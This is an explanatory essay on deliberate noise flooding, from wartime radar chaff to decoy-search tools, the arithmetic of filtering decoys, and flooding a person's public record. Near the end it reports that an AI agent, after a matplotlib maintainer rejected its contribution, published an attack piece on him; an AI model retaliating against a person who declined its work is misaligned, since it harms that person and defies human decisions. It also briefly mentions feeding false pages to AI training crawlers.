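# Deliberate noise flooding as a defence, and its effects on AI training data and human oversight

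## How decoys hide a signal

Noise flooding means adding large amounts of false or irrelevant material to what an observer collects, so that the true material is hard to find or use. People use it when they cannot avoid being observed. A search engine, for instance, has to receive a query before it can answer it. A decoy is a false item made to look genuine. Some people now send decoy searches to make the profiles that companies keep on them less accurate, some flood the public record about a person with false claims, and some website owners feed nonsense to the programs that gather text for training AI models. The method is much older than the web, and its simplest case comes from the air war over Germany.

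### Foil against radar

A radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. In the 1940s the echoes appeared as spikes or dots on a screen, and an operator judged from them where the aircraft were and how many had come. The operator could not tell one small object from another. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), a US government account of the effort to defeat enemy radar, a bundle of several thousand thin metal strips weighing less than two ounces gave the same echo as a bomber. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates with the pulse and sends it back strongly, so a little foil can return as strong an echo as a large airframe. Hugh Griffiths, a radar engineer writing in IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020), describes the result as a large, diffuse false target that lasts as long as the strips take to flutter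 down. The British code-named the strips "Window", but they are now usually called chaff.

British and German engineers each worked out how to jam radar with foil strips well before anyone used them in a raid. Griffiths explains that both sides held back because the enemy could pick the strips off the ground, work out what they did and use the same method. The Royal Air Force went first, over Hamburg on 24 July 1943. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the historian Alfred Price, who estimated that the RAF dropped 92 million strips that night and saved about 35 aircraft, assuming it would otherwise have lost the usual six per cent of the force. Four big raids on the city that summer killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people. According to *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, the RAF lost 87 bombers in 3,095 sorties,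 or 2.8 per cent; at six per cent it would have lost about 186.

Loss figures are weak evidence because weather and defences differed from raid to raid. The effects on the ground are better evidence. Instruments in the German control stations behaved as though thousands of aircraft were in the sky. Controllers told their night-fighter pilots that they could not help them, searchlights swung about aimlessly, and gunners switched from aimed fire to a general barrage.

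The bomber's echo stayed on the screen, but the foil added too many others to check before the aircraft had passed. Suppose a crew has time to investigate five echoes and cannot tell them apart. With one bomber and nine decoys, the crew has an even chance of picking the bomber. With 99 decoys, the chance falls to one in twenty. The cover lasted only until the strips reached the ground, but a bomber needed just a few minutes.

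German engineers soon found that they could tell foil from aircraft by its speed. Foil loses its forward motion almost at once and drifts with the wind, while a bomber keeps flying, so they built attachments that separated moving targets from stationary ones. The Allies responded with more foil and with a transmitter called Carpet, which covered the echoes with radio noise. German radar sets could not easily run their countermeasures to foil and Carpet together, so countering one left them exposed to the other. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy concluded that jamming on this scale cut the effectiveness of radar-aimed anti-aircraft fire to about a quarter of normal. The Board was praising its own side's programme, but it based the figure on the questioning of German gun crews and officers as well as on loss rates. The RAF Museum's *Window Bundle* entry is more reserved, describing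 the foil as effective at first, until the Luftwaffe found countermeasures.

The Board also estimated that some 4,000 German engineers were working on ways to counter jamming, about ten times the number of Americans devising it. Noise can therefore demand a lot of work from an observer even where a filter for it exists. Producing it also uses the sender's resources. American production of aluminium foil tripled during the war, and three-quarters of that capacity went into strips.

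### Obfuscation and its neighbours

Chaff may be the purest example of obfuscation, a much larger family of techniques, according to the media scholars Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015). Their book *Obfuscation* defines the term as "the deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to disrupt surveillance and data collection. Later they describe it as "the production of noise modeled on an existing signal", which adds the requirement that the noise resemble the signal. An observer who expects search queries could easily discard random static.

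Obfuscation in this sense includes more than noise flooding. Shoppers who swap supermarket loyalty cards, for example, add no records. They mix up real purchases so that no card describes one person. Noise flooding is the form of obfuscation that works by adding material, which need not be false. Brunton and Nissenbaum quote an English judge, Lord Justice Jacob, who complained in a 2007 patent case about litigants who hand over masses of documents without first sorting them. Even if every page is authentic, the important ones can escape notice, and the other side pays for the reading.

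Several other practices resemble flooding but work differently, most obviously hiding. *Internet Privacy*, Selinger's (2015) review of the book, lists privacy settings, pseudonyms, platforms that search engines cannot reach, and encrypted messages among the ways to make oneself obscure online. These all withhold something from the observer, whereas a flood delivers the true record along with the decoys. Herbert Burkert, reviewing the same book for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, stressed that obfuscation does not mean disappearance or erasure, and that it mainly gains time.

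Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without the key. Its designers can calculate how long an attacker would need to try every key, given the key's length and the attacker's computing power. Obfuscation rarely allows such a calculation, because its strength depends on who is looking, with what tools and for how long. The dependence on time is a serious weakness for digital records. The bomber needed cover for only minutes, but a log of searches may sit on a server for decades, and a decoy that passes every test today may fail one invented later. Brunton and Nissenbaum repeat a story told by Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in which robots from the future come back with better software and piece together people's lives from scattered records.

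Someone who floods a channel wants to clog it and doesn't need anyone to read the messages. A spammer also sends messages in bulk, but wants at least a few recipients to read them and buy something. During the protests over Russia's 2011 parliamentary elections, thousands of automated Twitter accounts began posting under the protesters' hashtags. Some of the posts praised Russia and others were gibberish. *How to Obfuscate*, a book excerpt published in Nautilus, describes how these posts buried the activists' own messages.

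People most often confuse noise flooding with persuasive disinformation, since both use falsehoods. A propagandist wants the audience to believe a particular story, whereas a flooder doesn't need them to believe anything. After the Guatemalan bishop Juan José Gerardi was murdered in 1998, according to the writer Francisco Goldman, the people whom the investigation threatened planted evidence against someone else, but they also produced so many witnesses and possible stories that investigators faced a growing number of hypotheses. Brunton gave a milder example in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*. French authorities couldn't ban the gadgets that warn drivers of police speed radar, so they put devices along the roads that set the gadgets off. Drivers know about the decoys but slow down anyway, because any warning might be real.

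Brunton and Nissenbaum make the same point in their 2011 paper *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, where they write that a person may add bad data to confuse an adversary, or merely to make the sorting slower and more expensive. The added time and expense depend on how well the observer can separate the bad data from the good.

### The arithmetic of detection

Privacy engineers still use the wartime word "chaff" for decoys. *Chaff-based profile obfuscation* (Balsa, 2019), a doctoral thesis from KU Leuven, studies chaff as a way to protect users without degrading the service they use, because the genuine query is still sent unaltered and still gets its answer. The observer must then label each query real or dummy, much as the German operator had to label each radar echo.

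Three numbers describe how well the labelling goes. Let p be the share of all records that are genuine. Let t be the rate at which the observer's test accepts genuine records, and f the rate at which it wrongly accepts decoys. Among the records that the test accepts, the genuine share is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The top of the fraction counts genuine records that pass. The bottom adds the decoys that pass with them.

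If a user sends nine decoys for every genuine record, p is 0.1. When the decoys are indistinguishable from genuine records, t and f are equal and cancel out, so 10 per cent of the records that pass the observer's test are genuine, however strict the test is. Suppose instead that the test accepts 90 per cent of genuine records and 1 per cent of decoys. Out of 1,000 records, 90 of the 100 genuine ones pass, as do 9 of the 900 decoys. About 91 per cent of the 99 records that pass are genuine, so the user has lost most of the protection while still sending nine decoys for each genuine record.

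The user could try to compensate by adding more decoys. At those rates, it takes 810 decoys per genuine record to reduce the genuine share to 10 per cent again, since 810 decoys at 1 per cent yield 8.1 false acceptances against 0.9 true ones. In the table, t stays at 0.9 and the share of decoys accepted varies.

| Decoys that pass the test (f) | Genuine share of accepted records, with 9 decoys per genuine record | Decoys per genuine record needed for a 10% share |
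|---|---|---|
| 90% (indistinguishable) | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 17% | 16 |
| 10% | 50% | 81 |
| 1% | 91% | 810 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 8,100 |

Doubling the number of decoys helps the user exactly as much as doubling f, the rate at which they pass as real. In practice, likeness matters more than number. Every extra decoy takes bandwidth or effort, or adds to the user's risk of standing out. The observer, however, may need to notice only one thing the decoys have in common, such as their timing or vocabulary, to reduce f for all of them at once, perhaps a hundredfold. If f falls to zero, no number of decoys helps. Chaff could rely on numbers for as long as it did because foil was cheap and the German countermeasures came late and worked badly together.

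The observer can usually lower f by making the test stricter, but a stricter test also throws out more genuine records. A gunner can't accept that loss, because any real bomber the test rejects can still drop its bombs. The loss often matters little to somebody building a profile of a person's interests, since half of a year's searches, cleanly separated from the decoys, may reveal nearly as much as all of them.

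Whether a 10 per cent share of genuine records is low enough to protect anyone depends on the observer. If an observer spends c to act on a record and gains g from each genuine one, acting is worthwhile whenever the genuine share is above c/g. An advertiser who earns twenty times the cost of an advert from each real prospect breaks even at 5 per cent, so they will carry on despite nine perfect decoys for every genuine record. An investigator who must spend a week on each lead probably will not.

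### Who the noise reaches

Noise can affect three audiences. The first is an observer building a profile, the intended target of TrackMeNot (fake searches) and AdNauseam (fake ad clicks). The second is an AI model in training, the target of tools that feed false pages to web crawlers. The third is a person who has to check what an AI system has produced, for whom noise is more material to read in limited time. For that person, p is called prevalence, the share of items under review that are of the kind the reviewer is looking for, such as serious errors. When prevalence is low, even a careful reviewer with a good test will find that many alarms are false.

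A model in training differs from the other two because it learns a little from everything that reaches it, rather than searching for one true record. A program called a crawler first fetches web pages, follows their links and saves what it finds. Developers then pass the saved pages through a curation pipeline. Extraction strips out menus, adverts and code to leave the main text. Filtering discards pages in unwanted languages, pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, and often pages that a separate scoring model rates as poor. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which can include pages generated from a single template. Developers mix the surviving text with books, computer code and other material, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions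 the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answers more likely. A false page can influence the model only through those adjustments, alongside the adjustments from all the other text. If the pipeline drops the page, it has no effect on the model, though it may still have wasted the crawler's time.

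## Fake searches and fake ad clicks as a privacy defence

In 2005 the US Department of Justice demanded a week of search records from Google. The following year the internet company AOL published three months of its users' searches with code numbers in place of names, and outsiders identified some of the users from what they had typed. Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum introduced TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends fake searches in the background, in 2006. Their later extension, AdNauseam, clicks on adverts without the user having to see them. Much of the appeal of both extensions is that they run on the user's own machine and need no cooperation from the company collecting the data.

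### How TrackMeNot makes a search

*On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) describes the program from its source code. On installation, the program fills a list with phrases from news feeds, adding more from a built-in file if the feeds supply too few. Then, at roughly the rate the user has chosen, it picks a phrase at random and sometimes alters it, for instance by keeping only the longest word or adding quotation marks. It sends the phrase with the same technical headers as the user's browser, so that a mismatched browser version doesn't reveal that the search is fake. In "burst mode" it follows up with several related searches in quick succession, as people often do.

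When the results arrive, the program may wait a little and click one of the links, avoiding adverts so that no advertiser has to pay. It then replaces an older phrase in the list with a word from the results page. It does the same with the results of the user's own searches, so over the weeks the list drifts towards the user's vocabulary, and each copy of the program ends up with a different list.

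The drift makes the decoys more lifelike but limits what they can hide. If somebody searches mostly about sailing, the decoys start to include sailing, and the search company still learns of that interest. Peddinti and Saxena conclude that the program could at best mask the particular queries within an area of interest. The program can't hide a name or telephone number typed into a real search, and the company still sees the user's internet address and cookies.

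### How AdNauseam clicks an advert

AdNauseam is built on an ordinary ad blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum explain in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* that it checks each request a web page makes against public lists of advertising and tracking addresses. It blocks requests that serve only to track, but downloads visible adverts because it needs their details. It keeps these adverts off the screen and stores them in a "vault", where users can look through the adverts they have been sent and see what advertisers seem to think of them.

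The user sets the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AdNauseam will click any given advert. For each click, it requests the advert's destination in the background, with the headers that a real click would produce. It refuses cookies and doesn't run any code that comes back, which protects the user from malicious adverts. However, an advertising network can reply first with code that the browser must run before the click counts, and in that case the network doesn't count AdNauseam's click. Howe and Nissenbaum had tried running the clicks in sealed-off invisible tabs, but had not found a version that was safe enough on every browser.

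The program leaves ads alone on sites that commit to a "Do Not Track" policy, because its designers object to tracking rather than to advertising itself.

### Four aims, four tests

The designers and critics of these tools often argue about whether they "work" while judging them by different aims. One aim is deniability, so that a user accused of a particular search can plausibly say that the program sent it. Another is to blur the user's profile, so that the company forms a wrong picture of their interests. Howe and Nissenbaum also want to make the pooled data of all users less accurate and so less valuable, which they call social privacy, and they want users to be able to protest openly against tracking. The table gives a test for each aim and shows what happens to that aim if the company learns to pick out the decoys.

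| Aim | Test of success | If the company can pick out the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a single search | Nobody can show that the person sent it | Fails |
| Blur a profile | The interests inferred after filtering are still wrong | Fails, unless the company gives up on the whole account |
| Make pooled data less valuable | Decoys distort the totals, or cost more to remove than the data earns | Succeeds only through the cost of sorting |
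| Protest | Companies or the public notice | Can still succeed |

Some of these aims conflict. A protest has to be noticed, but decoys meant to spoil pooled data should go unnoticed, or the company will discard everything from that user. AdNauseam's click setting lets users choose between the two. A user who sets it to click every advert protests visibly and may well be dropped from the data. That user is then free of click profiling, but the data on everyone else is unaffected.

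There is little evidence that AdNauseam achieves the aims that set it apart from an ad blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum loaded between 15 and 85 popular websites, depending on the test, and measured loading time, memory use and the number of outside companies contacted. AdNauseam did better than an unprotected browser and Adblock Plus, the most widely installed blocker at the time. It did worse than uBlock Origin, the blocker it builds on, because it has to download adverts to click them. Howe and Nissenbaum did not test whether advertising networks register the decoy clicks or whether the clicks change anyone's profile, and they leave both questions to future work. With the default settings, users see adverts only on sites that have promised not to track them, so there are no real clicks to hide. On these measurements, someone concerned only with their own privacy would do slightly better with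 uBlock Origin.

Google banned the AdNauseam extension from its Chrome store in January 2017. Users had downloaded more than 50,000 copies in about six months, most of them from that store. Google cited a rule that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later said that one extension should not both hide and block adverts. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that most blockers do both and remained in the store.

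### Filtering out the decoys

Success in the first two aims depends on how well the company can filter out the fake queries. Balsa developed a general model of the problem with Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz in 2012 and extends it in the thesis. A person sends real queries, and a generator adds dummy ones. The search company receives the mixed stream and could build a profile directly from it, called the observed profile. But a company that knows about the tool will first run a classifier that labels each query as real or dummy. It can also correct the profile for the generator's known patterns. The result is a filtered profile, and the user's protection is the difference between the filtered profile and the real one.

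Several designers of these tools measured the difference between the observed profile and the user's real one, in effect assuming that nobody would try to remove the noise.

The model also includes two measures for single queries. Deniability is the share of dummies among the queries that the company labels real, which is one minus the genuine share in the formula from the previous section. Undetectability is the share of real queries that the company wrongly labels as dummies, or one minus t. A tool can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

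Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz examined six systems and found weaknesses in their designs. GooPIR, for example, puts each real search term in a single query with several decoys that are about as common on the web, and always uses the same decoys for the same term. Each query looks safe alone, but a series of related searches can reveal the real terms. In their example, a user sends the queries "lion, airport, vacancy", "song, shower, leopard" and "stock, tiger, ribbon". Of the 27 ways to pick one term from each query, only one gives three big cats, which suggests that those were the real search terms.

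Another system, Plausibly Deniable Search, tries to choose decoys on topics far from the real one. That works only if the search company sorts topics the way the tool does. The tool might class searches for Justin Bieber, Toy Story and Disneyland as music, cartoons and amusement parks, and cover each with decoys on an unrelated subject. A company that files all three under children's entertainment will see that they share a theme. The designer can't rule this out, because search companies don't publish their methods and can change them at any time.

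Some generators added decoys so methodically that a company could infer something about the user's real searches. OQF-PIR moves a user's observed profile towards the population average by adding decoys only in topics where the user searches less than average. If the observed profile still shows an above-average interest in gardening, every gardening query in it must be real. PRAW is designed to make the observed profile as different as possible from the real one. The size of the difference depends predictably on the number of decoys, so a company that estimates the number knows roughly how much the profiles differ. A revised TrackMeNot could match a real topic with a fake one searched for equally often, which would leave the company with an even chance of guessing which is fake, however many decoys the program sends.

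Peddinti and Saxena tested an attack on TrackMeNot. They chose 60 people from the AOL records to cover heavy and light users, different search rhythms and different amounts of sensitive content. For a month, they replayed each person's searches from May 2006 through a browser running TrackMeNot. The attacker had the same person's searches from March and April, plus 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of TrackMeNot that had run for a week. Anyone can produce such decoys by installing the program. Peddinti and Saxena trained standard classifiers from a free software package to tell real searches from decoys by the words in them.

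On average, the classifiers identified 48.88 per cent of the real queries and misclassified 0.02 per cent of the decoys as real. At those rates, if a user sent a hundred decoys for every real search, about 96 per cent of the queries classified as real would still be genuine. The user would need more than 2,400 decoys per search to reduce that share to half. For one simulated user, the best classifier identified 56.25 per cent of the real queries whether TrackMeNot sent 30 decoys an hour or ten a minute.

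On average, TrackMeNot left about half of the real searches undetected but gave almost no deniability for the rest. The classifiers found about 12 per cent of the real searches of people who had made ten or fewer, and all those of some other users. The average uses the best-scoring classifier for each group of users, which makes the attack look a little stronger than any single classifier would.

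The real searches in the test dated from 2006, while the decoys came from news feeds some years later. Peddinti and Saxena argue that most searches don't depend on the date, but changes in the names and events people searched for could have made the decoys easier to spot. The attacker, however, had only two months of search history, used the classifiers largely unmodified, and ignored timing. A real search company could do better on all three counts, but it would need the person's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different user's history, the classifiers found none of the real queries.

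Later attacks worked without this kind of machine learning. SimAttack, which scores each query by its similarity to the user's past searches, identified up to 45.3 per cent of TrackMeNot users' real queries. Other researchers have told the decoys from real queries by their capital letters.

### What perfect decoys could hide

These results might only show that the decoys were poor, so Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, asked how well a tool could do with perfect decoys. In their model, the tool sends a block of N different queries, one of which is real. The attacker knows how the tool works and what the user tends to search for, and has unlimited computing power, but cannot interfere with the tool.

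They define three games that the attacker can try to win:

- Indistinguishability: pick out the real query from the block.
- Coverage: name a topic close to that of the real query.
- Imprecision: pick out the real query after being told roughly what it is about.

An attacker can always guess, so the chance of winning each of the three games is at least 1/N. An attacker who can pick out the real query can also name its topic, so poor decoys fail in all three games.

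The main result for the other two games is that, with perfect decoys, C × I is at least 1/N, where C is the attacker's best chance of naming the topic and I is the best chance of finding the query given the topic. The theorem assumes that the topic the attacker is told is at least as specific as the topic the tool tries to hide.

If a tool hides each real query in a block of 100, all on different topics, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of guessing the real topic. But an attacker who already knows the topic, perhaps because the user emailed a travel agent about Sardinia, can find the query at once. If all 100 queries are about Sardinia, the attacker knows the topic but has only a 1 per cent chance of picking the real query. With ten topics of ten queries each, both chances are 10 per cent. To keep both at 1 per cent, the tool would have to send 10,000 queries for every real one.

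Houssiau and colleagues also built a generator with perfect decoys in a simplified setting, where queries were a million random points in a square and each block held ten. It still fell clearly short of the theoretical limit. Their main model also favours the user because the attacker sees only a single block. Real searches come in series, as in the lion, leopard and tiger example.

The imprecision game matters because search companies can keep their logs for a long time. A topic that is secret today may come out later through a data breach or another company's files.

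### When the company doesn't filter

These results all describe what a company could do. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Firc, Klusáček and Malinka, 2025) tested what one company's system did. The experiment used the Czech search engine Seznam.cz, which shows users the interests it has inferred about them. The researchers set up accounts with identical personal details and ran 30 searches a day from each for ten days, about sport, technology and travel. One account also sent 90 decoy searches a day, each made of one to three random words from Czech, English, French and Spanish dictionaries.

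Decoy searches changed the top ten search results only slightly, but they moved the account's listed interests well away from those of an account without decoys. Seven decoys per real search had a larger effect than one. Czech decoys alone worked better than decoys in eight languages, possibly because the profiling system was built mainly for Czech. In another run, adding decoys also shifted the established profile of an account that had sent only real searches for five days.

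This is good evidence that crude decoys can alter a commercial profile when nobody removes them, but weaker evidence that they hide anything. Firc and colleagues compared the lists of interests partly by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose the plain account has ten interests and the noisy account has the same ten plus thirty others. The index is 10/40, or 0.25, which suggests a heavily disrupted profile even though every true interest is still on the list. Their other measure, which counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other, has the same problem. The study also used only one account for each condition, so the daily readings behind the statistical tests were not independent.

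The security writer Bruce Schneier has a similar doubt. In *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019), he treats obfuscation as a problem of signal and noise, and writes that "adding random noise doesn't do much to obfuscate the signal". One reader of the post gave the example of a person who clicks on twenty adverts for mountain bikes and one, at random, for a lawnmower, and whose interest in bikes is still obvious. Schneier makes an exception for broad surveillance by companies out for profit, against which noise "might be enough". He doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that a company with millions of profiles gains very little from removing the noise from any one of them, while an investigator with a particular suspect has much more to gain.

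Howe and Nissenbaum, who designed the tool, accept that it fails to protect users if an observer can accurately separate out the real queries. But they argue that a company able to filter will not necessarily do so, because filtering costs money and discarding suspect accounts loses data the company sells. If enough people used such tools, these losses would eventually make filtering unprofitable. The company would also have to decide whether to discard an account permanently or keep monitoring it in case the user stops using the tool.

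The argument about cost looks weak for search, since Peddinti and Saxena needed only free software and one spare copy of TrackMeNot. It is stronger for advertising, where websites, networks and trackers each see only part of what a user does. The argument about lost data depends on far more users than either tool has had. Balsa notes that when a tool has few users, a company can treat the decoys as background noise and process them as if they were real. The user's profile is then partly false, and it is unclear whether that is better than an accurate one. It could be worse if the decoys include words such as "bomb" or "HIV". If the tools became popular, a company could require a CAPTCHA whenever an account searched too often, which would push users towards search rates too low to protect them.

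Another defence of the tools is that they are a protest and should be judged as one. Houssiau and colleagues reject this. TrackMeNot's website told users that the tool would make accurate profiles significantly harder to build, and people who install it for that reason may search less carefully. The objection seems right for TrackMeNot but is weaker against AdNauseam, which blocks trackers whether or not its fake clicks achieve anything.

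### Secret keys, relays and calibrated noise

Decoys can be made almost impossible for an outsider to filter out in the special case where the sender and recipient share a secret key. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (1998), by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, describes how they can use the key to send a private message without encrypting it. The sender splits the message into numbered packets, adds to each a tag calculated from the packet and the key, and mixes in false packets with random tags. The recipient recalculates every tag and discards the packets whose tags don't match. An eavesdropper without the key can read every packet but can't tell which ones are real.

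In terms of the detection formula, the friend accepts every genuine packet and almost no chaff, while the enemy accepts both at the same rate. Packets can be as small as one bit. If the stream contains both a 0 and a 1 for every position in the message, it contains every possible message of that length, and the enemy cannot tell from the contents which one is real.

A TrackMeNot user also has a secret, since the browser can distinguish the fake searches from the real ones. But the program can't send every possible search, so it has to choose a few, and the company can analyse those choices. The real queries also reflect the user's lasting interests, and the company already has that user's past searches. Private information retrieval comes closer to Rivest's case. These cryptographic methods let someone fetch a record without the database's owner learning which one, but in the standard form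 the owner's computer has to work through every record, which is too slow for web search. According to *X-Search* (2018), response times for very large data stores are on the order of seconds, and the search company would have to agree to run the system.

Anonymity networks such as Tor hide who is searching, whereas decoys hide which of a known user's queries are real. Tor passes a user's traffic through a series of volunteers' computers, so the search company can read each query as typed but can't see where it came from. Tor therefore fails where decoys might help, for example when somebody has to log in to an account. It can also fail if the queries themselves identify the person, as AOL's users discovered. If a user combines Tor with decoys, an observer has to work out both who is searching and which queries are real, but searches are slower and there is more traffic. *X-Search* follows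 this combined approach with an intermediate server that hides who is asking and mixes in decoys. Balsa describes these decoys as past queries from other users, which means that people wrote them.

Differential privacy also adds noise, but with a calculated limit on what anyone can learn from the result. In its local form, each person randomises their data before sending it. For any two true values a person might have, the probability of sending a given report can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For example, each person answering an embarrassing yes-or-no survey question could first toss a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes then has a 3/4 chance of saying yes, compared with 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. The factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1,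 regardless of the observer's skill or other knowledge.

A tool that always includes the real query in its block can't offer such a guarantee. Any query missing from the block has zero probability of being the real one, and multiplying zero by a finite factor never gives a nonzero probability. To offer the guarantee, a tool must at least sometimes send altered queries in place of the real one. Firc and colleagues cite a method by Faggioli and Ferro that does this, which makes users' search results somewhat less relevant.

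The two kinds of noise also have opposite effects on pooled data. In the coin-toss survey, the share of people who say yes is a quarter plus half the true share, so the researcher can recover the total accurately while each person's true answer stays private. AdNauseam's designers, by contrast, want the totals to be wrong. Differential privacy still lets a company learn about its users as a group, so a company might welcome it, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the collection itself.

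A program could in principle send decoy prompts to a chatbot in the same way as decoy searches, and a language model would write far more convincing ones than TrackMeNot could assemble from news feeds. Hiding real conversations would still be harder than hiding real searches, because a search is a few words long, while a conversation can run to pages and reveal the user's job, family, health and way of writing. Each message follows from the one before, so a convincing decoy would have to be a whole conversation by a consistent invented person. The provider could also use a language model to compare that person with the account's history. Every decoy would use computing time, and often part of the user's paid usage allowance.

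## Flooding the public record about a person

TrackMeNot and AdNauseam add noise to the record of what a person does online. A person has much less control over what other people write about them. Once a false accusation has spread across social networks and search results, removing one copy changes little. One response is reputational jamming, which means flooding the public record about a person with so many false claims that readers stop believing any single one.

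### From the libel service to Stephenson's novel

The idea goes back to the cypherpunks, a movement of programmers and mathematicians who sought to protect privacy with cryptography in the early 1990s. In *more ideas on anonymity*, a message to the movement's mailing list, one of its founders, Eric Hughes (1993), suggested treating "anonymous libel" as a contradiction in terms. He proposed that readers presume an accusation is false if people won't put their name to it. The message doesn't mention flooding.

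The idea of flooding the record seems to have started as conference talk. *What If Widespread Disinformation Is the Solution to Fake News?*, a June 2019 article in Reason, describes a "libel service" that people would hire to defame them at random. The client could then answer any damaging post by saying it probably came from the service. The article's writer had heard Hughes explain the idea in the mid-1990s. When the writer contacted him again, Hughes thought it might have been his own idea but recalled that other people were discussing it too. A law professor who heard the pitch wondered why anyone would want to be defamed.

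The same article describes the "Encyclopedia Disinformatica" of Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher. It would have mixed plenty of false entries with true ones, to teach readers to check even a source that looked mostly right. Blaze wanted to encourage general scepticism rather than protect any one person. Both ideas were proposals, and Reason reports no attempt to build either.

The full campaign exists only in fiction. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), a woman called Maeve appears on television beside a well-known engineer, and strangers online abuse her and publish her private details. A programmer named Pluto offers to finish destroying her reputation. His bots have counted more than 73,000 different defamatory statements about her, and he plans to add many more as text, images and video. He would spread them evenly over every kind of insult because,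 he says, casual readers would believe an accusation that most of the posts repeated. He would also announce the campaign and publish statistics on its progress. Since the posts would still be slander, Maeve would have to promise not to sue him.

The libel service and Pluto's campaign both work only if readers know about the flood, because otherwise readers would just see a very large number of accusations.

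In the novel, the campaign works on most readers, although a stubborn minority keep picking whichever claims suit them. Tamez and Loof (2026, *Journal of Science Fiction*) describe what happens later in the plot. Pluto gives his tools away, bots end up producing most online content, and only people who can pay for human editors get reliable information.

### The argument in four steps

The case for reputational jamming has four premises:

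1. Readers meet many contradictory claims about the person.
2. They cannot tell which of the claims are true.
3. They therefore discount all of them.
4. The discount protects the person's good name.

A perfectly careful reader would treat the third step as a matter of probability. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a stranger has committed fraud. The chance that somebody will post an accusation is 60 per cent if the stranger is guilty and 2 per cent if the stranger is innocent. An accusation therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 30, which raises the reader's estimate from 1 to about 23 per cent.

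A flood may produce the same accusation whether or not the stranger is guilty. The more likely it is to do so, the less a reader learns from seeing the accusation.

| Chance that the flood produces the accusation | Reader's estimate of guilt after seeing it |
|---|---|
| No flood | 23% |
| 0.1% | 22% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Even a modest flood gives a lot of protection if it covers the accusation in question, but little if it doesn't, as the 0.1 per cent row shows. Bots that call a woman an idiot or a gold-digger would almost never generate a post alleging that she took £40,000 from a named charity in March 2019, so that post would be nearly as convincing as it would be without the flood. As with decoy searches, how closely the false posts resemble the real one matters more than how many there are. To hide a detailed accusation, the jammer would have to publish equally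 detailed false ones, and some of those might convince an employer or the police.

Real readers also depart from the four steps. They may never see the contradictory claims, because they usually arrive through a link or a search for something specific. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. *When Bots Byte Back* describes the rejection as routine, since the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published an attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked straight to the attack rather than to his reply. This is the target's own estimate and not a proper sample, but it suggests that many people judge from the page in front of them.

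Shambaugh doesn't think these readers were foolish, because the attack was well written and checking every claim one reads is far too much work. Readers who couldn't check the claims believed them anyway, so the second premise can hold while the third fails.

Repetition may make this worse. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. An evenly spread flood would still repeat each of its insults thousands of times. The usual experiments present unrelated statements rather than an announced flood of contradictory ones, so they don't show that jamming would backfire, but they make it unsafe to assume that a false claim is harmless because readers have a reason to doubt it.

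Journalists could also make a decoy more credible by repeating it. A CJR report on viral news found that many news sites barely checked the claims they passed on. They linked to other outlets, which often cited others in turn, and the chain frequently ended at a social media post. If a decoy spread this way, readers would see a news story with no sign that it began in a flood.

The skewed claims Pluto warned about are hard to avoid, because people who attack a reputation usually have a purpose and repeat the accusation that serves it. In a survey for the Global Reporting Centre's *Not just words*, 63 per cent of the journalists said their reputations were attacked at least monthly, and 19 per cent said daily. Suppose that 60,000 of the 73,000 statements about Maeve made the same accusation. To reduce it to a tenth of the record, Pluto would have to add 527,000 statements saying something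 else, plus nine more each time her enemies repeated the accusation. Bots could manage that, but anyone who searched for the accusation would still find it 60,000 times.

The fourth premise also has problems, because a reader who distrusts everything written about a person will distrust the praise too. That matters to anyone whose income depends on a good reputation, such as a freelancer with years of high ratings. Rosamond (2019), in *From Reputation Capital to Reputation Warfare*, argues that constant online scoring has made reputations less stable, and that some people have learned to profit from the instability. Her main example is Steve Bannon's use of online trolls in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A political campaign can gamble on everyone's reputation becoming less certain, but an ordinary job applicant is more likely to lose, since an employer with several candidates can choose someone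 whose record raises fewer questions.

Some harms also don't depend on people believing that a fake is real. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, reviewed incidents from 2022 to 2026 involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or audio made with AI. The main harms were sexual images that people made of others they knew, cloned voices in scam calls, and fraud that played on victims' emotions. A schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake, so flooding the school with more fakes would hardly help her.

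### What false denials achieve

The best evidence on the third premise comes from research on the "liar's dividend". The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term for the advantage a guilty person gains when the public knows that fakes are common. That person can plausibly call a genuine recording a fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as one minus the probability that the audience assigns to a genuine recording being authentic. If viewers think that three in ten such recordings are fakes and can't tell which, the dividend is 0.3. The aim of reputational jamming would be to raise that number for one person.

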